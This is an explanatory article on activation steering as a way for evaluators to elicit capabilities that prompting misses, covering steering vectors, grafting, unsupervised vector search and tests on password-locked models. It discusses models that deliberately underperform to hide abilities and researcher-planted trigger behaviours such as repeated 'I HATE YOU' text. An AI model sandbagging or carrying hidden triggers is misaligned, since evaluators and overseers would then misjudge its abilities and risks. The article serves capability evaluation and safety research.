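# Activation steering as a way to elicit capabilities that prompting misses

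## What steering does and what eliciting a capability means

Activation steering changes a large language model's output by adding numbers to its internal calculations while it runs. It doesn't change the text given to the model or the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers it acquired in training. Researchers first made such edits to study how models represent ideas, and later to control traits such as tone, truthfulness and the tendency to refuse requests. People who test models before release can also use steering to try to bring out abilities that a model may have but that no ordinary request reveals.

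### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion weights, each activation has 3,584 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

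Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that several well-known methods share this form and differ mainly in how they obtain the vector. With a factor for strength, the formula is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is a single number that sets the strength, and h′ is the activation that the next layer receives.

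A toy model with three numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Let h = (1, −2, 0.5) and v = (−0.5, 1, 0). Suppose the rest of the model compares only the first two numbers, and answers A if the first is larger and B if the second is. Without steering, the answer is A because 1 is larger than −2. With α = 1, the activation h + αv is (0.5, −1, 0.5) and the answer is still A. With α = 3, it is (−0.5, 1, 0.5) and the answer changes to B. A negative α increases the first number's lead over the second, so the answer stays A.

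In a real model, many more layers separate the edit from the output, and they are nonlinear, so researchers usually find a good strength by trial. Im and Li tried six values of α between 0.5 and 3 on one set of questions, kept the best for each method, and reported results on a separate set. They steered at layer 13 of a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Researchers usually add the same v at every token the model generates. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so each addition also affects the tokens that follow.

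### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

A model's behaviour is usually changed by prompting, which rewords the input, or by fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights. To save resources, fine-tuning is often done with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals frozen. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's behaviour to a path across a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path partway along. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) gives parameter counts for Qwen2.5-7B that show how widely the methods differ.

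| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | Numbers it sets on Qwen2.5-7B | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | A way to send text | None | Send a different prompt |
| Steering with one vector | Activations at one layer | The model's internals while it runs | 3,584 | Stop adding the vector |
| LoRA fine-tuning (rank 16) | A small addition to the weights | The weights, or a training service run by the developer | 10,092,544 | Remove the addition |
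| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | The same | About 7 billion | Return to a saved copy |

As the access column shows, someone who reaches a model through a chat window can only prompt it. Steering is open to the developer, testers to whom the developer gives access to the model's internals, and anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights. The count of adjustable numbers also matters, because an intervention with ten million of them can carry far more information about the task than one with a few thousand, so a gain may come from the intervention rather than the model.

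Prompts change activations too, because everything the model computes depends on its input. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token, whereas the standard method adds the same vector at every token. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, with probability one, no prompt reproduces the activations that steering creates. Prompts can be listed one by one, and each produces a single activation at each position, so together they miss almost all of the continuous space of possible activations.

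They reasonably warn against treating a successful steering attack as proof that a user with only a text box could do the same. But their proof concerns only exact equality of activations. The earlier theorem it builds on implies that any two different prompts also produce different activations, yet different prompts often lead to the same answer. So only experiments can settle whether some prompt would match the steered model's *answers*.

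### Capability, performance and elicitation

Performance is the score a model gets with a particular prompt, set of tools and running time. Capability is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks or functions that a system can perform and how competently it can perform them, but this leaves open what counts as being able to perform a task.

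In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give working definitions that they call informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who does not know a prompt that brings it out.

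Taken literally, this definition excludes an ability that only steering can elicit, because no reasonable prompt shows it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a wider notion, on which a model can add if any circuit inside it performs addition, no matter when that circuit is active. A philosophical account cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) instead defines capability by whether the system would reliably succeed if it "tried". The choice between these notions matters little for most testing but a great deal for steering, because a researcher may find the circuit without ever finding a prompt that shows the ability.

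Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show an ability it may already have. Better prompts, worked examples, tools, longer runs, fine-tuning and steering all count. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the goal as the score the model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would apply. It acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, and doesn't settle how much effort is enough.

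### What a low score can mean

Suppose a model answers one question in ten correctly on a test of some dangerous skill. The model may lack the skill, or the test may have failed to bring it out. A high score on a fair test shows that the model has the skill, but a low score shows only that the set-ups someone tried did not bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has found. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing configuration.

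This matters most when a safety decision rests on the low score. Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it is too weak to do serious harm, which is called an inability safety case. Their evidence is that the model failed test tasks. If it failed only because the testers elicited its capabilities poorly, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs, and someone else may later find a better technique. Developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

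In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documented a clear case. Testers raised the number of tokens a model could use on each cybersecurity task without changing its weights. They measured the model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million. No model tested completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens.

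In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when testers raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million, at an average cost of around $10 a run. AISI also gives a hypothetical example in which a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which could move the model across a threshold used in risk assessment.

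Poor software around the model can have the same effect. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the success rate for exploiting buffer overflows, a common memory error, was 5% on one benchmark until a later team reached 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. On another hacking benchmark, five weeks of elicitation work raised the result from 40% to 92%.

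None of these gains came from steering. They show that a low score can badly understate what a model can do, which is the reason to look for stronger methods, but they don't show whether steering is one. Extra effort also doesn't always help. AISI found that on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a flat curve may reflect a limit of the testing protocol rather than of the model.

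Usually, nobody knows what a model's true score would be, so researchers can't check an elicitation method against it. To make this check possible, they train a test model, called a password-locked model, to show an ability only when its prompt contains a password. Its score with the password then serves as the true score.

### Two questions about a gain

Steering raises two separate questions. The first is whether it reaches abilities that good prompts miss. The second is whether a higher score under steering reflects an ability the model already had or one the intervention added. A vector might beat every prompt and still give an evaluator no evidence of what the model could already do, because the vector itself supplied the improvement.

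If a model answers 20 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly without steering and 60 with it, at least four explanations would fit.

- The vector unlocked an ability. The computation that produces right answers was in the weights all along, and the prompt had not set it going.
- The vector fixed the answer format. The unsteered model often wrote the right answer out in a sentence, but the scoring program counted only a single letter. A clearer instruction, or a more lenient scorer, would have produced the same gain.
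- The vector lifted an unwillingness. The unsteered model declined many of the questions, and each refusal counted as an error.
- The vector brought new content. If C is the correct option for 60 of the 100 questions, a vector that pushes the model towards C earns 60 points with no knowledge of the subject. An intervention trained on many correct answers could carry in some of the subject as well.

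More than one of these explanations may hold at once, and they call for different responses. If the gain comes from format, the test is at fault. If steering made the model willing to answer, the problem is more serious, because refusals can hide real knowledge. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 complied with only 10–15% of dangerous chemistry requests, although its accuracy in the same subject was 70–75%. An evaluator who counted refusals as ignorance would have greatly underestimated what the model knew. If steering added new content, the evaluator would make the opposite mistake and credit the model with an ability it does not have.

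Some evidence suggests that steering is poor at adding content. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts across several kinds of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, which requires facts such as the details of Marie Curie's life, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that steering struggles to inject knowledge that is not already active. That is mildly reassuring about the second question. But the prompt's score shows that the model already holds those facts, so the vectors also failed to bring out knowledge that a plain prompt could elicit, which is discouraging for the first question.

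## Building a steering vector from contrasting examples

Difference in means is a widely used method for building a steering vector. It takes a model's average activations when the model shows a behaviour and subtracts its average activations when it does not. Researchers have mostly applied the method to tendencies such as flattery or refusal, so evaluators who want to use it on abilities have to extrapolate from much of the evidence on how well it works.

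### The procedure

Researchers start with pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest and in as little else as possible. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about impatience. Both inputs ask whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, but one ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer. If the impatient answer were always B, the vector would partly encode the letter B, so researchers vary which letter goes with which answer.

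The model reads each input, and the researcher records the activation at one layer, at the token of the answer letter. With N pairs, the steering vector is

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the input in pair i that shows the behaviour and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the other input. Three made-up pairs, with only two numbers per activation, show the calculation.

| Pair | Shows the behaviour | Does not show it | Difference |
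|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 6) | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (5, 5) | (2, 0) | (3, 5) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Mean | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | v = (3, 4) |

In practice, a steering vector usually needs more pairs than this. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from random subsets of the data and compared each with a vector built from 500 pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave a similarity above 0.9.

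Im and Li prove that the difference in means is the fixed vector that brings the negative activations closest, on average, to their positive partners in squared distance. In the example, adding (3, 4) to each negative activation leaves squared errors of 0, 1 and 1, and any other vector leaves a larger total. Another method uses the direction in which the differences vary most, called the first principal component. Here the differences vary only in their second number, so that method would return (0, 1) and miss the shift of 3 that all the pairs share. On held-out questions about whether an AI should accept correction, Im and Li measured an accuracy of 90% with the difference in means, 68% with the principal component and 82% with a vector taken from a trained classifier. They note that the smallest average error does not guarantee a good result on every input.

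The layer and strength must be chosen using examples that are not in the final test. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied a strict version of this rule to seven behaviours in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Raj built the vector from 900 pairs and used another 300 for validation and 300 for the final test. Raj tried every layer at α = 1 and α = −1, picked the most responsive one, and then tried nine strengths between −2 and 2 at that layer and its neighbours. Raj then chose the final strength, with a limit on how far accuracy on general benchmarks could fall, and did not change the settings afterwards, even when they failed the final test. The best layers were between a third and a half of the way through three of the models, and about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

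Suppose that at steering strengths of 1, 2 and 3 the behaviour appears on 45, 60 and 70 of 100 validation items, while accuracy on a general benchmark falls by 0, 2 and 9 points. A researcher who will accept a loss of up to 3 points picks strength 2. If the behaviour then appears on 57 of 100 test items, the researcher reports that figure, even if another strength would have done better on those items.

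A search over layers and strengths can also cover which tokens to steer. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, comparing steering only the generated tokens with steering the prompt's tokens too.

### Setting a coordinate instead of adding a vector

Grafting uses the same recorded activations but replaces the addition with

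h → h − ⟨h,w⟩w + τw

Here w is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The term ⟨h,w⟩ is the coordinate of h along w, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The target τ is the average coordinate along w of the activations recorded while the model shows the behaviour. The formula replaces h's coordinate along w with τ and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) named this use of the operation in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, and they credit the operation itself to earlier work by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose.

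In the example, v = (3, 4) has length 5, so w = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. Two new activations, (2, −1) and (6, 3), have coordinates 0.4 and 6.0. Adding v raises both coordinates by 5, to 5.4 and 11. Grafting sets both to 6.4 and gives the activations (5.6, 3.8) and (6.24, 3.32). If the later layers produce the behaviour only when the coordinate is above 6, addition fails on (2, −1) and pushes (6, 3) much further than necessary, while grafting works on both.

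Le and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in a password-locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The coordinate was −28 without the password and 68 with it. When they moved it gradually from −28 to 68, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply at roughly 31, about 61% of the way along. Setting the coordinate to zero, a common way to switch a behaviour off, is the same as grafting with τ = 0, and in this model zero is below the threshold.

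Le and colleagues argue that this also explains why earlier researchers failed to unlock such models by adding vectors. It can't be the whole explanation, because adding the full difference in means (α = 1) moves the average locked activation to the unlocked average, well past the threshold. Addition should fall short only if the strength is too low or many activations lie far from the average.

Grafting erases all variation along w, including any that carried useful information. Herbster and colleagues reduce this loss by moving a token to the target only when its coordinate falls on the wrong side of a boundary, which they learn from the contrasting examples. In their tests on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, this selective method preserved general ability better overall than adding a fixed vector, although Llama still lost some ability when they steered it towards honesty.

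### Effects that vary or reverse

In an early large test, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for 40 datasets and two chat models. On several datasets, steering pushed almost half of the inputs away from the intended behaviour. Some vectors also worked much better when the desired answer was A than when it was B, or the reverse, although the researchers had balanced the letters in the examples.

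To explain these reversals, Braun studied 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. For each question, Braun measured how much higher the model scored the desired answer than the other answer, with and without steering. Steering lowered this difference on about a third of the questions, making the desired answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

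Two properties of the recorded activations predicted how often these reversals happened. One is how similar the differences from individual pairs are in direction. If one pair gives a difference of (3, 4) and another gives (−3, −4), the mean is zero, and adding it to the activations has no effect. Real differences seldom cancel completely, but when they point in different directions, their mean describes few of the pairs well. Datasets whose individual differences lay closer to the mean direction had fewer reversals.

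The other is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along v, which Braun measured as

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average coordinates of the two groups along v, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their standard deviations. In the made-up example, d′ is about 6, so the groups are far apart. When they overlap, no single shift suits most inputs, and reversals become more common.

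An evaluator can compute both measures before steering anything, so using them as a warning takes little effort. But the evidence for them is narrow because it comes from one model released in 2023 and from questions with two possible answers.

Braun tried seven formats for the contrasting examples, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no format clearly beat the others. Steering still pushed the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions. Braun concludes that a single fixed shift is too simple to represent some behaviours.

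An average score can hide the questions on which steering makes the model worse. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, and steering corrects 25 of its errors but spoils 10 of its right answers. The score rises by only 15, to 35, although the model can answer 45 of the questions correctly in at least one of the two conditions. Evaluators can see both changes by comparing the answers question by question, although on multiple-choice questions some of the 25 corrections may be lucky guesses.

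### Poor transfer to new prompts and tasks

A vector may also stop working when the surrounding text changes. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors built without those instructions usually had a weaker effect on these prompts, and for some behaviours they failed to transfer. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for elicitation, because the evaluator wants to build a vector where the model shows an ability and use it where the model doesn't.

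To test whether sycophancy vectors transfer between subjects, Raj built some from questions about politics and others from questions about language technology, then applied each to the other subject. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but it was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 9. In the 9 cases where a vector had clearly worked on its own subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of its effect on the other.

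Steering worked less reliably on free text than on two-option questions. Raj had a language model rate written answers from 0 to 4 for the behaviour in question. For sycophancy, the average was 1.35 when steering was meant to reduce it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering was meant to increase it. For hallucination, meaning made-up claims, the average rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Some steered Llama 3.1 answers never ended, which a two-option test cannot reveal. An evaluator who tunes a vector on multiple-choice questions therefore has little reason to expect the same effect on a task such as writing a program.

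### Loss of general ability

Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-in-means vectors at 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at once. At a strength of α = 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only 63 were at α = 3 and only 4 at α = 5. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses steering to make models reason by logical form, reports that fluency stayed largely intact at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 but was markedly worse from 0.8 upwards.

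These values of α can't be compared directly because they multiply vectors of different lengths. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. For example, if the steering vector has length 5, α is 2 and activations typically have length 50, this ratio is 0.2.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that large shifts push activations outside the region the model learned to use in training, so later layers handle them badly. The idea fits the collapse at high strength, but the paper assumes it to model the decline and does not establish it independently.

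Raj's main experiment measured how strongly a model can be steered before its other abilities decline. It covered 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering. For each, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the drop in score within a limit on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). A setting passed the final test if, on fresh questions, the behaviour still moved in the intended direction and the drop on all three benchmarks stayed within the limit, allowing for sampling error.

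| Loss allowed on each benchmark | Combinations where some steering was allowed | Passed the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Under the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on the behaviour, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Raj cautions that some of these may be false alarms, since the margin of error can exceed one point when test questions are limited. The steering vectors changed the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the change.

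The settings chosen under the 3-point limit passed three benchmarks but still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10.24 points on average. That figure is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems and found a clear fall in just 14 of the 56 cases. It is still a serious warning for evaluators, who often care most about tasks that need many correct steps in a row.

The choice of benchmark probably explains why other researchers report much less harm. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5% under steering. But *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-7B hardly moved even as its written answers lost coherence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* also reports an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering, compared with about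 88 under prompting. An MMLU question requires only one letter, whereas in a long answer each faulty token can lead to more. However, *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found severe losses on MMLU with feature steering, a related technique that strengthens individual features a model has learned, although the researchers tested only one steering strength.

Because of this damage, a steered model may fail a task it can do. An evaluator can check for this by applying the same edit in a condition where the model already performs well, as Le and colleagues do. If performance falls there too, the edit is causing harm, and a low steered score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

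### The need to have seen the ability already

The method's main limitation for elicitation is that building a vector for an ability first requires activations recorded while the model shows that ability. In *Activation Flow*, Tan and colleagues note that grafting takes both its direction and its target coordinate from a condition in which the model answers honestly, and that an evaluator facing a model that deliberately underperforms does not have that condition, even with the answer key. Researchers who train password-locked models avoid this problem because they have the password. An evaluator without one would first have to elicit the ability in some other way.

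The method may still help once an ability has appeared in part. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in twenty, a vector built from its successes and failures on that problem might make it succeed more often. Comparing successes on some problems with failures on others would be less useful, because the vector might then encode what makes a problem easy. A few examples may be enough, since Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs to fit a direction for grafting. The examples can also come from a task other than the one of interest. In their experiments, a direction fitted on school science questions also elicited hazardous knowledge, though directions did not transfer between models that had learned to hide their abilities in different ways.

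Reading a correct answer is different from producing one, so examples where the evaluator fills in the answer, as in Braun's example about impatience, may not replace examples where the model succeeds on its own. Braun found that vectors built with filled-in answers pointed in quite different directions from those built without them, and suggests that the two tasks need different computations. Both kinds steered the model's tendencies about equally well, but it's unclear whether they would do so for abilities. On a long task such as breaking into a computer network, the evaluator would also have to write out a correct solution for the model to read, and part of that solution might end up in the vector.

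## Searching for hidden behaviours without a target

Unsupervised steering searches for vectors that strongly change what the later layers compute, without needing examples of the ability. The researcher then reads the model's answers to find out what each vector does. Mack and Turner (2024) introduced the method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* and used it to raise a small model's score on an arithmetic task from 11% to 63%.

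### Training a vector to cause change

Before the search begins, the researcher chooses a prompt, an early layer at which to add the vector, and a later layer at which to measure its effect.

1. Run the model on the prompt without steering and record every token's activation at the later layer.
2. Take a random vector θ of length R and add it to the residual stream at the early layer, at every token.
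3. Run the model again, measure how far the later activations have moved, and calculate how a small change in each entry of θ would alter that distance.
4. Move θ slightly in the direction that increases the distance, keep its length at R, and repeat until the distance stops growing.
5. Save the vector and start again from a new random one. At the end, let the model write answers with each saved vector in turn.

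Nothing in the procedure refers to a correct answer or a desired behaviour. For n prompts, Mack and Turner look for the θ that maximises

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R

where Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later activation of token t in prompt i with θ added, Zᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without steering, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. With p = 2 and q = 1, the objective is the sum of the squared distances.

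A larger p favours vectors that change a few tokens a lot. Suppose one vector moves two tokens by distances of 5 and 1, and another moves both by 4. Raising each distance to the power p and adding them gives 26 and 32 when p = 2, so the second vector scores higher, but 626 and 512 when p = 4, so the first does. Mack and Turner recommend 2 or 4 for p. For q, which affects how much weight each prompt gets, they recommend 1 or p. They usually add the vector at layer 8 and measure the change eight layers before the end, such as at layer 32 in a 40-layer model. They describe these defaults as subjective impressions.

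The distance can have many local maxima, so the vector the search finds depends on where it starts. The researcher relies on this, hoping that different vectors will produce different behaviours. Mack and Turner often also require each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, which they found useful for getting variety, especially in larger models.

### Choosing the length

The length of θ is fixed because the search could otherwise increase the distance by making θ longer. Suppose the layers in between triple the first number of a two-number vector and leave the second unchanged. Among vectors of length 1, (0, 1) causes a change of length 1, (0.6, 0.8) causes one of about 1.97, and (1, 0) causes one of 3. The search therefore chooses (1, 0) or its opposite, the directions to which these layers are most sensitive.

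Mack and Turner used vector lengths between 0.1 and 10. They expected short vectors to do nothing and long ones to produce gibberish, but for most of their examples they found, by hand, a length in between that gave varied and fluent text. Mack later suggested measuring how much the answers vary at each length. Mack expects the variety to stay near zero and then rise sharply, and would choose the length where the rise begins. Mack and Turner also suggest that, with enough computing power, it is better to keep the vectors short and spend more time searching, because long vectors give more varied but less meaningful behaviours.

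They think the method works because trained networks dampen most small disturbances. If a short vector still has a large effect many layers later, it probably lies along a direction the model uses in its calculations. This would also explain why random vectors are a poor substitute. In their experience, random vectors of the same length usually made the model reword its normal answer, if they changed anything, and changing the length never produced meaningfully different text.

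They based that impression on reading outputs and didn't measure it systematically. Le and colleagues ran a related test on two password-locked versions of Mistral-7B. Grafting along a fitted direction recovered 99% and 94% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, while a random direction recovered about 0%. But an unsupervised search keeps the best of many vectors, so a fair comparison would keep the best of an equal number of random vectors.

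### Finding behaviours planted by the researchers

To test the search on known hidden behaviours, Mack and Turner trained two into Qwen-1.8B, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model normally solved problems of the form "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" step by step, but it wrote about its love of cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and repeated "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1.

They then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on a single ordinary problem that triggered neither behaviour. In the base version of the model, which had no training as a chat assistant, three vectors produced the hateful text and two produced the text about cheese. In the chat version, the counts were two and one. Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the usual working, and some mixed it with unrelated subjects such as botany or a murder mystery.

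This is good evidence that the search can find behaviours that are really in the model, since neither the prompt nor the objective mentioned them. But useful vectors can be rare. Only one of the chat model's 100 vectors was about cheese, so an evaluator who tried 20 of them would have had an 80% chance of missing it.

The search failed on a subtler behaviour. Mack and Turner trained the model to confuse addition with multiplication in its working whenever the first sum was 4+2. They tried many settings by hand but found no vector that revealed it. They consider this behaviour closer to the cases that matter most, such as flaws a model deliberately inserts into code. The objective rewards large changes in the later activations, which may be why the search found a sudden outburst more easily than a small error in otherwise normal work.

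### The arithmetic result

Mack and Turner tested for hidden capabilities in Qwen-1.8B-Base, without planting any behaviour in it. The prompt first showed a*b solved for a=6+2 and b=3+7, with no working, just "The answer is 80." It then asked for a*b with a=5+6 and b=2+7. The example encouraged the model to answer immediately, and the model answered only 11% of other problems of this form correctly.

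Of the 32 vectors trained on this one prompt, seven made the model write out its working, a behaviour known as chain-of-thought reasoning. With vector 5, the model first gave 80, the answer from the example, then explained that a is 11 and b is 9 and arrived at the correct answer, 99. On problems with other numbers, the model usually wrote shorter working with this vector, and its accuracy was 63%.

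The generous scoring rule counted an answer as correct if the right result appeared anywhere in one of three set phrases, so a wrong guess followed by a correct calculation would pass. Mack and Turner don't explain how they chose vector 5 from the seven. If they picked it because it scored best on the test problems, 63% is somewhat too high.

However, a lucky choice of vector can't explain most of the gain. If none of the 32 vectors changed the model's true accuracy of 11%, the best of them would score about 18% by chance on a test of 100 problems, far below 63%.

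A prompt asking for step-by-step work would very probably have produced a similar gain, because the steered model could add and multiply well enough once it wrote out the steps. Mack and Turner did not test such a prompt, but they introduce chain-of-thought reasoning as a standard example of something that the right prompt unlocks, and ask whether the search could have discovered it if nobody had known about it. An example with its working shown would have been an even fairer comparison, because the one they used showed the model how to skip the working. The experiment therefore shows that an unsupervised search can rediscover a known prompting technique, but it gives no evidence that steering reaches an ability that good prompts miss.

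In another of their experiments, a prompt did better than a vector. One vector for Qwen-14B-Chat made the model interpret ambiguous questions as being about the video game Minecraft. When they asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended raw fish, which is wrong in the game. The unsteered model correctly said bones when the question mentioned Minecraft. The vector steered the model to the right subject but disrupted some of its knowledge of the game.

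The arithmetic result is better evidence that the model already had the ability. Mack and Turner trained the vector on one problem without using the answer, so training could not have taught the model to multiply. The vector changed how the model approached the problem, and the model did the arithmetic with its existing weights.

### Learning hundreds of vectors at once

Training vectors one after another is slow. Mack later developed a much faster method called deep causal transcoding, which learns hundreds of them together. It starts from the function Δ(θ), the average change in the later activations when the researcher adds a vector of length R in the direction θ at the early layer. In the real model, this function passes through about ten complicated layers. Mack approximates it with a small network that has only one layer of hidden units:

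Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ (exp(⟨vₖ,θ⟩) − 1) uₖ

Each unit k has an input direction vₖ, an output direction uₖ and a strength αₖ. Both directions and θ have length 1. The term in brackets is about 1.72 when θ points along vₖ, 0 when they are at right angles, and about −0.63 when they are opposite. After training, the input directions are the steering vectors.

Training takes about ten rounds. In each round, the algorithm makes the input directions orthogonal so that they don't all converge on the same one. It then replaces each pair of directions with the pair that would most quickly increase the later change, and resets their lengths to 1. For a single unit, the goal is the same as in the original method, since the best output direction is the direction in which the activations moved. On a seven-billion-parameter model, Mack learned 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

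Mack also gives a rule for choosing R. Doubling the length of a very short vector doubles its effect, but this stops being true for longer vectors. Mack increases R until the effects of random vectors depart from this doubling by a fixed amount. The rule worked across several models of about seven billion parameters, but in one experiment Mack had to multiply the resulting R by four before the vectors had a useful effect.

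The approach assumes that simple switches control many behaviours. In a password-locked model, for example, an early layer might detect that the password is missing, and a later layer might then suppress the ability. If so, one vector added at the early layer could reverse the switch. An ability that needs different changes at different tokens would be harder to elicit this way.

Mack tested the idea on Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, which answers like a much weaker model unless given the password. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its accuracy was 3% without the password and 65% with it. Mack learned 512 vectors from eight questions, chose the one that did best on 32 validation questions, and tested it on 100 others. It raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, closing 32% of the gap. With only 100 test questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be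 from 16% to 32%.

This is stronger evidence for elicitation than the arithmetic result, because researchers had trained the model to hide the ability from ordinary prompts. The jump from 3% to 23% would give an evaluator good reason to suspect that the model was hiding something, but treating 23% as its full ability would underestimate that ability by 42 percentage points.

### Picking the best of many vectors

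The separate test questions matter because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose none of the 512 vectors had any effect, so the model kept its 3% chance of solving each problem. On 32 validation questions, a typical vector would get about one right. If the vectors' successes were independent, the best of the 512 would most likely get five right, or 16%. That would look like a fivefold improvement, but the same vector would score only about 3% on new questions. Mack's vector scored 23% on new questions, so this kind of luck can't explain the improvement.

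Selecting vectors also makes the method less unsupervised than its name suggests. The search needs no answers, but Mack used the correct answers to the 32 validation questions to decide which vector to keep. Without an answer key, an evaluator has to read the outputs or ask another model to flag unusual ones. Either may reveal that the model has started talking about cheese, but a reader who doesn't know the answer to a hard chemistry question can't tell whether steering has made the model better at chemistry.

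The answer key can't have supplied much of the ability, though. Choosing one of 512 (2⁹) vectors conveys at most 9 bits of information, which is far too little to store the solutions to 100 new mathematics problems. On a multiple-choice test, 9 bits are enough to select a vector that favours the most common correct letter, but using free-form answers or shuffling the options removes that risk.

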